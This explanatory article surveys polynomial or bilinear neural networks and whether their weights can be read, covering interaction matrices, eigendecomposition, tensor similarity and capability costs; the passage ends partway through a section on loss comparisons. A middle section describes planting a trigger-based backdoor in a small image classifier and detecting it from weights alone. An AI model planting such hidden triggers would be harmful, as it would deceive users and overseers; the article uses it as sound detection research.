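# Are neural networks built so that their weights can be read worth adopting?

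## What is a polynomial network, and why might its weights be easier to read?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. The numbers that control this arithmetic are called weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit the data. A large language model has billions of weights. Anyone with a copy of the model can print them all, but the printout gives almost no idea of what the model will do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the internals of trained networks to try to work out what they compute.

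Most researchers in the field build tools to study existing networks, but a smaller group wants to change the network itself. They propose replacing the few operations that make the weights hard to analyse with multiplications, so that the whole model consists of additions and multiplications. Such a model is a polynomial, like x² + 3xy but with far more variables and terms. Researchers also use the terms "multilinear model" and "tensor network" (a tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions, and a matrix is a tensor with two). Mathematicians have good methods for breaking such objects into simpler parts, and the group is relying on those methods to work on language models too.

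### Attention, MLP layers and the nonlinearity

Current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each token's position. Two kinds of layer update these vectors in turn. Attention layers move information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately, computing new information from the vector there. MLP layers contain about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023).

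The classic MLP layer multiplies the input vector x by a matrix L, which gives a longer list of hidden numbers. It then applies an elementwise nonlinearity called ReLU, which acts on each hidden number separately, keeping the positive ones and setting the negative ones to zero. Finally, it multiplies the result by a second matrix, D, to get the output. Without a nonlinearity, D and L could be combined into a single matrix, and the layer could compute only weighted sums of its inputs.

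*Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network* (2025) describes a different layer, SwiGLU, as the common choice in modern transformers. SwiGLU has two input matrices, L and R. It applies Swish to each entry of Lx, then multiplies the result entry by entry with Rx. Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies a number z by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with z. A bilinear layer is SwiGLU without Swish. In the table, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and l and r are single rows of L and R.

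| Layer | Formula | What one hidden unit computes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU MLP | D ReLU(Lx) | max(0, l·x) |
| SwiGLU | D(Swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx) | Swish(l·x) × (r·x) |
| Bilinear layer | D(Lx ⊙ Rx) | (l·x) × (r·x) |

The bilinear layer is still nonlinear because each unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. Its output therefore contains squares and products of the inputs, and doubling the input quadruples the output.

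### One unit by hand

Take a hidden unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and let its two rows of weights be L = (1, 1) and R = (1, −1). The bilinear unit computes

(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) = x₁² − x₂².

Nobody has to run the unit on any data to learn this, because the algebra holds for every pair of numbers.

The same result fits in a small table. The entry in row i and column j is the i-th weight in L times the j-th weight in R, which gives the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ. Here the rows are (1, −1) and (1, −1). The two off-diagonal entries, −1 and +1, cancel because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product. Averaging the table with its mirror image across the diagonal removes this redundancy and leaves diag(1, −1), with 1 for x₁², −1 for x₂², and zeros elsewhere. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this table an interaction matrix and show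 that the averaging never changes what the unit computes. Different weights can also have the same interaction matrix, and therefore compute the same function, as (2, 2) and (½, −½) do with the pair above.

Each diagonal entry of the interaction matrix is the weight on the square of one input. Each off-diagonal entry is a gate, in which one input scales the effect of another. For example, with L = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1), the unit computes x₁x₂, and its interaction matrix has ½ in both off-diagonal places and zeros on the diagonal. So the effect of one input can depend on another in a bilinear layer too, and the interaction matrix lists every such dependence with its strength. Appending a constant 1 to the input also allows linear terms, since (1 + x₁)x₂ = x₂ + x₁x₂.

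In a ReLU unit with weights (1, 1), which computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), the effect of changing x₁ depends on the value of x₂. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1 if x₂ is 2, by 0.5 if x₂ is −0.5, and not at all if x₂ is −5.

ReLU weights also fix the function completely, and for one unit the rule "add, then cut off at zero" is as short as the polynomial. The difference appears when a layer adds up many units. Suppose one bilinear unit computes x₁² − x₂², a second computes x₂², and the output is their sum. Adding the two interaction matrices gives diag(1, 0), so the output is x₁². The x₂ terms cancel, which you can't see from either unit alone. However many hidden units the layer has, each output has one interaction matrix, with as many rows and columns as there are inputs. ReLU units don't combine this way, because each switches on at its own boundary. A layer of n ReLU units can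 have up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off, each with its own formula.

Sharkey describes the obstacle to reading a ReLU layer's weights as circular. One can write the layer as Lx multiplied, entry by entry, by a list of ones and zeros that marks which units are on. But finding that list for a given input requires running the input through the layer, which is the computation to be explained. In a bilinear layer, the corresponding multiplier is Rx, a plain weighted sum.

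Networks seem to represent a concept, such as "this word is a negation", as a direction spread over many coordinates rather than as a single coordinate like x₁, and to have more of these directions than coordinates. Interpretability researchers call the directions features and call having more of them than coordinates superposition. If the input to a bilinear layer is a sum of features, the output is still a sum of contributions from pairs of features. Sharkey calls such layers "additively pairwise nonlinear" and standard MLP layers "fully nonlinear", because in a standard layer the contribution of one feature depends on all the others in a way that no sum over pairs reproduces.

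This makes the layer easier to analyse, but still not easy. One small language model that Pearce and colleagues trained has a width of 512, so each output has an interaction matrix with 262,144 entries. Sharkey openly assumes that people can make sense of a linear map of almost any size, if necessary by looking at its largest coefficients first. He adds that if they cannot, the whole field is in trouble, because even a large linear regression would be too hard to interpret.

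### Attention, and what happens when layers stack

Replacing the MLP layers is not enough to make a transformer polynomial, because standard attention uses softmax, which is not a polynomial. Attention computes a score for each pair of positions, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Each weight therefore depends on all the scores. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding a third position with a score of 3 lowers the first weight to 0.24, although the first score is still 2.

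Riggs (2026), in *Tensor Transformer Variants Are Surprisingly Performant*, uses a version without softmax. Let X be the matrix with one row for each position. Bilinear attention computes two tables of scores, each with its own pair of query and key matrices Q and K, and multiplies them entry by entry:

Bilinear attention pattern = (XQ₁K₁ᵀXᵀ) ⊙ (XQ₂K₂ᵀXᵀ).

As in ordinary attention, this pattern then multiplies XV, a linear transformation of the vectors at each position. Each score contains X twice, the product of two scores contains it four times, and XV adds one more, so the layer is a polynomial of degree 5. The attention weights need not sum to one and can be negative. A transformer with bilinear MLP layers and bilinear attention is called a tensor transformer. The label can be slightly inexact, since Riggs also normalises the queries and keys, which he acknowledges leaves a small portion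 of his model outside the polynomial form.

A polynomial of a polynomial is also a polynomial, so stacking polynomial layers still gives a polynomial, but of higher degree. A stack of n bilinear layers has degree up to 2ⁿ (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025, *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*), so three layers can reach degree 8 and twelve can reach 4,096. For three layers of width 512, a table with a coefficient for every combination of eight inputs would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store or read. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, avoid writing out the full table by keeping it as a chain of small tables, one for each layer. They use the chain to compute certain properties of the whole, such as how similar two models are.

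A polynomial network's weights alone determine that enormous table, whereas a standard transformer has no equivalent that its weights alone determine. *TensorLens* (Atad et al., 2026) writes an entire standard transformer, including activations and normalisation, as one linear operator, but that operator changes with the input.

### Reading the weights and explaining after the fact

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) divides interpretability methods by when they make a model transparent. Post-hoc methods apply outside tools to a finished model. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's internal activity as a short list of features. Its reconstruction is never exact, so the explanation fits a slightly different model from the real one. Gao and colleagues call this difference a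 fidelity gap. Intrinsic methods, which include polynomial architectures, build readable parts into the model's own computation.

Weight-based interpretability uses a model's weights as the evidence for an explanation. Most current tools instead require the researcher to run the model on a sample of inputs and look for patterns, so they miss any mechanism that none of those inputs activates. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. An explanation drawn from the weights covers all inputs, including those that contain the trigger.

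Reading the weights has the opposite weakness, because you cannot tell from them which inputs occur in practice. A large entry in an interaction matrix matters little if the two features never occur together. Sharkey suggests concentrating on pairs that often do, but finding those pairs requires data. Pearce and colleagues also have to choose which outputs to analyze. In a classifier with a single bilinear layer, the choice is obvious, since each class has its own output. In their deeper language models, they take the outputs from sparse autoencoders trained on data, which they list as a limitation. So far, "weight-based" describes how these researchers connect inputs to outputs inside a layer, not how they name those inputs and outputs.

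Gao and colleagues note that models transparent by construction used to lack the power for complex language tasks. One such family adds up separate functions of single inputs and pairs of inputs, and a person can inspect each function. A single bilinear layer is similar, but each of its pair functions is a constant times the product of the two inputs. Stacking layers restores the power, but the model is no longer a short list of pairs. The case for reading weights still has to be made for these stacked models.

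### Where the proposal came from

The bilinear layer predates attempts to read its weights. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, credits it to Mnih and Hinton (2007), citing a 2016 paper by Dauphin and colleagues. Shazeer, at Google, wanted to improve language models. He tried several layers of the SwiGLU type and found that the bilinear one performed better than ReLU and nearly as well as SwiGLU, but he had no explanation for why any of them worked.

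In May 2023 Sharkey, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, used bilinear layers to extend a mathematical framework that Elhage and colleagues had published in 2021. The framework describes small transformers as sums of paths from input to output, but it left out MLP layers because their nonlinearity made the algebra intractable. Sharkey's note includes them for a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. The MLP part of his formula splits into terms for words that reach the MLP layer directly, words that first pass through attention on one side of the multiplication, and words that pass through attention on both sides. He ran no experiments. He says the evidence for competitive performance came from models of about 120 million parameters, and he calls the later part of the note, on how layers construct features, more speculative.

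Experiments came in 2024, first in *Weight-based Decomposition* and then in a fuller study by Pearce, Sharkey and colleagues. They conclude that bilinear layers are an "interpretable drop-in replacement" for current activation functions. This is a claim about both readability and performance, and the experiments behind it were modest in scale. The image classifiers in the main analysis had one bilinear layer, and the largest language model the group trained itself had 335 million parameters. In the language models, the group replaced only the MLP layers and left attention unchanged.

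Few people work on this approach. Dooms co-wrote the 2024 study, the 2025 paper on stacked layers and the 2026 paper on comparing models. Riggs, who co-wrote the last of these, has guessed that four or five people work on the approach full time. In *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey from outside this group, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) found only "a handful of very recent works" that analyse language models' multilinear structure itself.

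### What adoption could mean

Proponents and critics of polynomial networks can mean quite different things by the term, and evidence for one kind may be only weak evidence for another.

In the most ambitious sense, adoption means that a frontier developer such as OpenAI or Google trains its largest general-purpose models this way. Judging whether that is worthwhile requires measuring the penalty at very large scale, since a small penalty in a model of a few hundred million parameters may grow or shrink in one a thousand times the size. It also requires some evidence that the reading methods still work at that scale, because they would be the company's reason for accepting the penalty.

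Riggs puts more weight on narrow systems. In *Black Boxes for Low Stakes, Interpretable AI for High Stakes* he imagines small models that do one job in a bank, an electric grid or a hospital, where failure has serious consequences. A buyer there might accept a less efficient model if engineers could debug it cleanly and make strong claims about its robustness. Efficiency at frontier scale hardly matters for these systems. The case for them depends on whether anyone can make such claims about a working system, and Riggs writes that he has not yet solved interpretability even with all the advantages of the architecture.

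Researchers can also study polynomial networks without deploying them. Some already do, including some who aren't proponents. For example, *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses a transformer with bilinear MLP layers to prove results about how transformers learn from examples in their prompt. A model used this way can be small and somewhat worse than its rivals, but it has to resemble standard networks closely enough that findings about it also hold for them. Measuring training cost can't establish whether it does.

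## What has reading the weights delivered so far?

The best results come from networks with a single bilinear layer. Researchers can decompose the weights of such a layer exactly, and the parts are often interpretable. Results for deeper networks are fewer and concern narrower questions, such as whether retraining has changed what a model computes.

### From pairs of inputs to a sum of squares

An interaction matrix can be hard to read even when it is small, because each input appears in many pairs. Pearce and colleagues remove the pairs with eigendecomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra. For a symmetric matrix, it finds a set of directions at right angles to one another (the eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on) and a number for each (the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on). The output then becomes

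output = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each term measures how well the input matches a single direction, squares the result and multiplies it by a fixed number. The sum exactly equals the layer's original output for every input.

Take the gate x₁x₂, whose interaction matrix has ½ in both off-diagonal places. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the formula gives

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

The first square is larger when the inputs have the same sign, and the second is larger when their signs differ. Because of the squaring, an input that matches a direction has the same effect as one that matches its opposite. Only the sign of the eigenvalue shows whether the direction raises or lowers the output.

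Researchers can sort the terms by the size of their eigenvalues. If only a few are large, they can drop the rest and describe the output with a handful of directions. A matrix like this is called low-rank, or nearly so. Algebra doesn't guarantee that training will produce such matrices, so the group had to check trained models.

### Digits and trousers

The first experiments used a classifier with one bilinear layer, trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each digit has its own output and therefore its own set of eigenvectors, up to 512 in the model shown. Only a small fraction had sizable eigenvalues, and keeping just a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

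Since each eigenvector is a direction in the input, the group could draw it as an image. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors match the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom part. The negative ones are harder to read, but they generally match strokes that a 5 shouldn't have, such as an upward curve at the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the eigenvectors match edges, including the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers. When the group retrained the digit model from a different random start, the top eigenvector was much the same, with a similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical.

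How clean these pictures look depends on how the model is trained. Without precautions, the eigenvectors put weight on stray pixels near the border of the image, a sign that the model has learned accidental features of the training set. Adding random noise to the training images largely removed these artefacts and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Pearce and colleagues tried several other methods, including dropout and other kinds of noise, and judged this one the best compromise between readable features and accuracy. Their explanation of why it helps is not quite consistent. In the main text, they attribute the improvement to the noise leaving fewer important eigenvectors, but measurements in an appendix show that it leaves more of them, each concentrated on fewer pixels. In those measurements, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of important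 eigenvectors. The appendix is probably more reliable than the main text on this point because it reports the measurements.

Pictures that look sensible can mislead, so two further experiments matter more. One used a puzzle that Stephen Casper set in 2023, in which the solver has to work out the hidden rule a network uses to sort digit images. Under the rule, an image is "true" if it closely resembles one particular picture of a 1, or the negative of that picture. In the group's bilinear model, a single large eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector was the hidden picture. Earlier solvers had needed several methods, the original data and a hint. But the group solved an easier version of the puzzle, because their method doesn't work on the network Casper supplied and they trained a bilinear one on the same task instead.

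In the other experiment the group built adversarial masks, patterns that make a classifier go wrong when added to an image. They calculated the masks from the eigenvectors without running the model. The masks lowered accuracy much more than shuffled versions did, and pushed the model towards the digit the group had chosen. For the model trained without noise, a mask covering only the outer border was enough, although fewer than 1% of images have anything in those pixels. The eigenvectors therefore describe something the model uses, including what leads it to make mistakes.

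### A circuit in a small language model

For the language models, the group got its features from sparse autoencoders it trained on the inputs and outputs of the MLP layers. The interaction matrix then shows which pairs of input features produce a given output feature.

The main example comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature in layer 4 makes words such as "good" and "safe" more likely. Its largest interactions pair a negation feature, for words such as "not" and "never", with a feature that favours negative words such as "bad". Neither has much effect through its own square. Both must be present, as in a logical AND, to flip the expected mood of the next word from negative to positive.

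Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are far larger in magnitude than the others. The activity computed from these two alone correlated at 0.66 with the feature's real activity, rising to 0.76 where the activity was strong. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for a little under half of the variance. Pearce and colleagues say that they "cherry-pick" this circuit. They think a similar one would be harder to find in a conventional MLP layer, which is plausible, but they didn't run the comparison.

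They also looked at output features more broadly in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave most features a correlation above 0.75. These figures cover only inputs on which the feature is active, and they depend heavily on the autoencoder. In one test, the group trained five autoencoders on the same layer, each for twice as long as the last. From the shortest run to the longest, reconstruction quality improved by about 10%, while the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The layer's weights were the same throughout, so whether a layer looks simple depends on which output directions a researcher examines.

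The group hopes that weight-based circuits could one day support safety guarantees. If a circuit accounts for most of a layer's weights, the size of the remainder might limit how far the layer can stray from the explanation. The group has not proved such a limit for any model.

### Comparing two networks without data

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is whether two networks compute the same function. Researchers who have rebuilt part of a network from simpler pieces need to know whether the copy still does the same job, and developers who have retrained a model need to know what changed. The group sets three conditions for a good measure:

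- It should depend on the models and not on a sample of data.
- It should ignore any change to the weights that leaves the function as it was.
- Computing it should stay affordable for large networks.

Comparing outputs on test data fails the first condition. Comparing weights entry by entry fails the second, because renumbering the hidden units changes the weights without changing the function.

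An even simpler change of this kind is to swap L and R in a bilinear layer. The layer multiplies Lx by Rx entry by entry, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. The swapped layer therefore gives the same output for every input, but its weights can look completely different. The earlier unit with L = (1, 1) and R = (1, −1) computes x₁² − x₂². Its weights, written as one list, are (1, 1, 1, −1) before the swap and (1, −1, 1, 1) after it. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for unrelated lists, and here it is 0.

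Averaging each interaction matrix with its transpose solves the problem. The swapped unit's matrix, with rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1), averages to diag(1, −1), like the original unit's. Every quadratic polynomial has exactly one averaged matrix, and the same holds for higher degrees if one averages over all orderings of the inputs. Two models then score 1 exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other.

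The comparison still needs a rule for how much each coefficient counts. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues imagine giving both models the same random input, with every coordinate drawn from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), multiplying the two outputs and averaging over all possible inputs. Usually one would have to estimate this by sampling. For polynomials, however, mathematicians know the average of every product of Gaussian variables. The average of x₁²x₂² is 1, for example, and the average of x₁⁴ is 3. The answer therefore follows from the coefficients. For two quadratic functions f and g with averaged tables A and B, it is

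average of f(x)g(x) = 2⟨A, B⟩ + tr(A)·tr(B).

Here ⟨A, B⟩ means multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding up the results, and tr means adding up the diagonal. The group divides this quantity by the square root of the product of its values for f with itself and for g with itself. This gives a score between −1 and 1, which they call tensor similarity.

Suppose f is x₁² − x₂² and g is x₁². Then A is diag(1, −1) and B is diag(1, 0). The formula gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2 for f with g, 4 for f with itself and 3 for g with itself, so the similarity is 2/√12, or about 0.58. The same calculation works for one output at a time, such as the output for the digit 9.

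The score uses no data, but it assumes Gaussian inputs, and real inputs aren't Gaussian. The group tested how much this matters on one-layer models that had to find the second-highest of four numbers. They drew the numbers from nine different distributions and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the models' actual outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight distributions, but 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. The correct answer there is never the last number, so many of the weights don't affect the model's output on those inputs, yet they still count in the score. Large networks may well have many directions that real inputs never use, and a test with four numbers can't show how much that would distort a comparison.

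### The backdoor experiment

To try the measure on behaviour that ordinary test images would not reveal, the group planted a backdoor in a small one-layer bilinear classifier. They first trained it on about 73,000 photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They then continued training after adding a small black diamond to the upper-right corner of 10% of the images and labelling those images as 9. The attack succeeded 96% of the time. Accuracy on clean images was 85% in training and 81% in testing, so the usual checks would have missed the backdoor.

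The group saved copies of the model before and after planting the backdoor and compared them all with one another. They summarised each comparison with Δ, the average similarity between copies from the same period minus the average similarity between copies from different periods. A higher Δ means a sharper break between the periods.

| Measure | What it requires | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of outputs on clean images | Clean test images | 0.09 |
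| Cosine similarity of the raw weights | Weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | Weights | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | Weights | 0.43 |
| Similarity of outputs on images with the diamond | Knowing the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity showed that the function had changed, and the scores for single digits showed that the change was concentrated in the output for 9. This is an advance on comparing outputs, which would have revealed little without the trigger. However, the scores don't identify which hidden units carry the backdoor or which pixels set it off, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown detection more thoroughly than attribution. In a one-layer model, an obvious next step is to draw the eigenvectors for the digit 9 and look for a diamond.

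The method also needs a trusted earlier copy of the model. A hospital that buys a model with a backdoor already in it has nothing to compare it with. A change in one output can also be innocent. In another experiment on the same house numbers, the group trained a model on the digits 0 to 4 and then added the remaining digits one at a time. When they later left out the 9s, the score for that digit fell sharply, and it recovered when they brought the 9s back. A low score gives a developer a reason to look at the 9s, but it doesn't show whether anyone tampered with them.

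The largest language model in the study was an attention-only transformer with two layers and 2.9 million parameters. The group compared 101 copies saved during training. Tensor similarity separated them into distinct stages, while the other measures only distinguished the earliest copies from the rest. This shows that tensor similarity can be calculated for bilinear attention, although the model is tiny by current standards and has no MLP layers.

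### What happens when layers stack

Each additional bilinear layer doubles the highest possible degree, which is how twelve layers reach 4,096. The number of different terms grows much faster. This is the count for a network with only ten inputs:

| Bilinear layers | Highest degree | Possible terms with 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 66 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,001 |
| 3 | 8 | 43,758 |
| 4 | 16 | 5,311,735 |

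Real layers have hundreds or thousands of inputs. Bilinear attention makes the growth even steeper because it has degree 5. A block with bilinear attention followed by a bilinear MLP layer multiplies the degree by 10, so twelve blocks could reach a degree of a trillion.

Running the network doesn't require writing out these terms, and Dooms and colleagues show that some kinds of analysis don't either. The tables of a three-layer network can be pictured as a tree. The top layer takes two copies of the second layer's output, each of these takes two copies of the first layer's output, and each of those takes two copies of the input, for eight in total. All copies within a layer are identical, so anything a researcher works out for one holds for the rest.

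This makes it possible to compare two deep models one layer at a time. The first step is to calculate a table of overlaps between every layer 1 output in one model and every layer 1 output in the other. At each later layer, the overlaps depend on the layers below only through the previous layer's table. For bilinear layers, each step takes a few matrix multiplications, so the work grows in proportion to the number of layers, even though the degree doubles with each one. Tensor similarity uses this procedure for its deeper models.

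Dooms and colleagues use the same idea to simplify a single network, in three steps:

1. Starting at the input, they rewrite each layer's table so that its outputs are at right angles and of equal length, and pass the leftover factor up to the next layer. The network still computes the same function.
2. Starting at the output, they calculate how much each direction between two layers contributes to the final result. This uses eigenvectors again, but now the whole network determines which directions count as important.
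3. They drop the least important directions.

The user chooses how far the simplified network's full table of coefficients may differ from the original's, and the method is guaranteed to keep enough directions to stay within that limit, without ever building the table. The guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy of the predictions, which the group leaves for later work. Memory is the main practical obstacle, because the largest tables grow with the cube of the layer's width. At a width of 4,096, each would have about 69 billion entries.

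They tested this on a three-layer model that read house numbers with about 85% accuracy. Removing about 70% of the directions between layers did not reduce accuracy, and removing 90% reduced it only a little. Analysing the layers separately gave between 83 and 229 effective directions at each of the four connections, while analysing the network as a whole showed that it needed only between 2 and 13. Studying the layers separately cannot reveal this simpler structure, which is the best evidence so far that the algebra of stacked layers is useful.

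The group could trace the last layer's eigenvectors straight back to the image and get recognisable digits because the first two layers were nearly linear. In those layers, about 90% of the weight (measured by the norm of the tables) was on interactions with the constant 1 that the model appends to its inputs, and multiplying an input by a constant is a linear operation. Only the last layer made much use of multiplying inputs together. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models, with more complicated interactions across layers, to be harder to interpret.

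Tensor similarity is also less able to ignore irrelevant differences in the weights when layers are stacked. In one layer, averaging the coefficient table over the order of its inputs removes all such differences. In a stack, the full averaging would require the enormous table that the method is designed to avoid, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues average each layer separately, which misses some differences. For example, suppose a first layer computes x₁x₂, x₁² and x₂². A second layer could produce x₁²x₂² either by squaring the first of these or by multiplying the other two. After layer-by-layer averaging, the tables for these two networks have no non-zero entry in common, so their ordinary cosine similarity would be 0 even though they compute the same function. The group compared copies of its language model from a single training run, which is less exposed to this problem than comparing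 two networks that started from different random weights.

### Scale

A single bilinear layer B also satisfies B(ax) = a²B(x) for any number a. Scaling the input therefore changes the length of the output but not its direction, and in this sense the layer's behaviour is independent of scale.

This is true of the bare layer, but not once a transformer adds the layer's output to its input. The sum is x + B(x), and scaling the input by a gives ax + a²B(x). If x is (1, 0) and B(x) is (0, 1), the sum is (1, 1). Tripling the input gives (3, 9), which points in a different direction. Dividing x by its length before computing both terms would restore the property, but dividing by a length is not a polynomial operation. To avoid this problem, Dooms and colleagues use a form of normalisation that becomes a fixed number after training, so they can fold it into the weights. The tensor similarity study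 also limits normalisation. Its language model has one normalisation step, near the output, which divides everything by a single number computed from the first token.

Scale independence isn't always worth keeping. Setting a to −1 in B(ax) = a²B(x) gives B(−x) = B(x), so a bare bilinear layer can't distinguish an input from its negative. This limited the models in the second-highest-number task. On the six distributions that were symmetric around zero, they stayed at about 50% accuracy, or 39% in one case, while on the other three they passed 90%. Adding the input back to the output, or appending a constant 1 to the input, gives the layer linear terms that let it distinguish x from −x, but those terms also remove the scale independence.

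When a function mixes terms of different degrees, the size of the input determines which terms matter, and the coefficients don't contain that information. For example, the similarity between x + x² and x is 0.5 for standard Gaussian inputs, 0.99 if the inputs are typically ten times smaller, and 0.19 if they are three times larger. Anyone who ranks coefficients or compares models from the weights alone is therefore implicitly assuming a typical input size.

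### Exact descriptions and short ones

In 2026 Riggs wrote that he can't yet interpret even a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. He is trying to reverse-engineer one language task and some toy algorithmic tasks, which he still finds really hard. He thinks the bottleneck is conceptual, because tensor networks let researchers calculate more or less anything they can define, but researchers don't yet know how to define simplicity, a feature or a circuit.

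His difficulty is that an exact description may not be a short one. A full list of a deep polynomial network's coefficients is exact, but far too long to help anyone. The same problem arises even in small networks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained one bilinear layer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. Tensor similarity showed that the layer kept reorganising itself after it had reached perfect accuracy on examples held back from training. The short description came from an earlier analysis of a different network, by Neel Nanda and colleagues in 2023, which found that such networks represent the numbers as waves of a few particular frequencies.

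Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, try to put this difference into a formula. They treat an explanation as a message and measure both its length and the length of the corrections needed to make it match the network. The best explanation is the shortest one whose corrections stay below a limit the user sets. Polynomial networks help mostly with the corrections, since one can calculate from the weights how far a simplified version departs from the original.

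The length of the message is harder to measure. Gauderis and colleagues divide it into the length needed to write down the parts and their connections, which a computer can calculate, and the length needed to relate each part to ideas a person already has, which depends on the reader. Shortening the first can lengthen the second, and they state that "mathematical simplicity does not guarantee human understanding." They consider a simplification worthwhile only if it shortens the first by more than it lengthens the second. They argue that the two usually shrink together in practice, and appeal to a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. Their proofs don't depend on the conjecture, but the hope that compression will lead to understanding does. They leave turning the framework into practical tools to future work.

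Work on the missing definitions has begun. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) replaces the single directions that a sparse autoencoder uses with quadratic functions, whose shape researchers can read from the weights. For example, x₁² + x₂² is constant around a ring, which no single direction can pick out. If networks store some concepts as curves or surfaces, a definition of "feature" that allows only straight lines will miss them. The paper leaves open which shapes different models tend to use.

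Tarasov and colleagues, who are outside the group, take a similar view. They say tensor methods give interpretability researchers a better way to write down what a model computes, and they rank interpretability as the least developed area in their survey after tokenization. They didn't compare the main studies in a table because each one analyses a different kind of object. This also makes it hard to tell whether the field's methods are getting better at explaining models or are only being applied to new ones.

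Riggs, who has committed his own research to this direction, estimates a 40% chance that it solves the full problem. He is much more pessimistic about interpretability without tensor networks. People who hear how well his models perform often suggest that he train larger ones, but he writes that scaling up is not among his ten most useful projects because he wants better interpretability first.

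## How much capability does a polynomial model cost?

Polynomial models seem to lose little capability at the sizes researchers have tested. Bilinear MLP layers have needed between 0% and about 6% more training data than SwiGLU. Replacing softmax attention as well took about 4% more data in the one direct comparison, which used models of around 500 million parameters. The results were much worse in smaller models. All of these models are far smaller than frontier models.

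Researchers usually measure performance by loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each actual next token in a text. Lower is better, and a loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%. A fair comparison also has to hold something equal, such as training data or training time. A design that learns more from each batch of text but takes longer to process it may reach a lower loss than another design with equal data, but only match it in equal training time.

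### Replacing only the MLP layers

The oldest figures come from Shazeer, who trained transformers for 524,288 steps each to fill in missing stretches of text. SwiGLU and bilinear layers have three weight matrices where a ReLU layer has two, so he cut their hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and the amount of arithmetic the same.

A year later, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021), a second Google team that also included Shazeer, repeated the comparison in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They tested dozens of changes to the transformer under the same conditions, including the bilinear layer, which they called LiGLU. Their model had 223 million parameters, and Shazeer's earlier model had the same dimensions, so Sharkey's figure of about 120 million for the early evidence is probably too low.

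The table compares their final losses with those of the small models that Pearce and colleagues trained on children's stories. Each row uses a different set-up, so losses are only comparable within a row.

| Comparison | Parameters | Held equal | ReLU | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer | about 223 million | Parameters, arithmetic, steps | 1.677 | 1.648 | 1.636 |
| Fedus and colleagues | 223 million | Parameters, arithmetic, steps | 1.838 | 1.798 | 1.789 |
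| Pearce and colleagues | about 30 million | Parameters, data | – | 1.337 | 1.321 |
| Pearce and colleagues | about 30 million | Parameters, training time | – | 1.337 | 1.336 |

In the two Google studies, the bilinear layer achieved 71% and 82% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. The remaining gap in loss, 0.012 in one study and 0.009 in the other, means that the bilinear model gave the right token about 1% less probability on average than SwiGLU did. The gap was larger early in training, at 0.016 and 0.022 after 65,536 steps. This narrowing would be encouraging for bilinear layers if it held up, but each final loss comes from a single run, and repeated short runs of the same model varied by 0.003 to 0.010.

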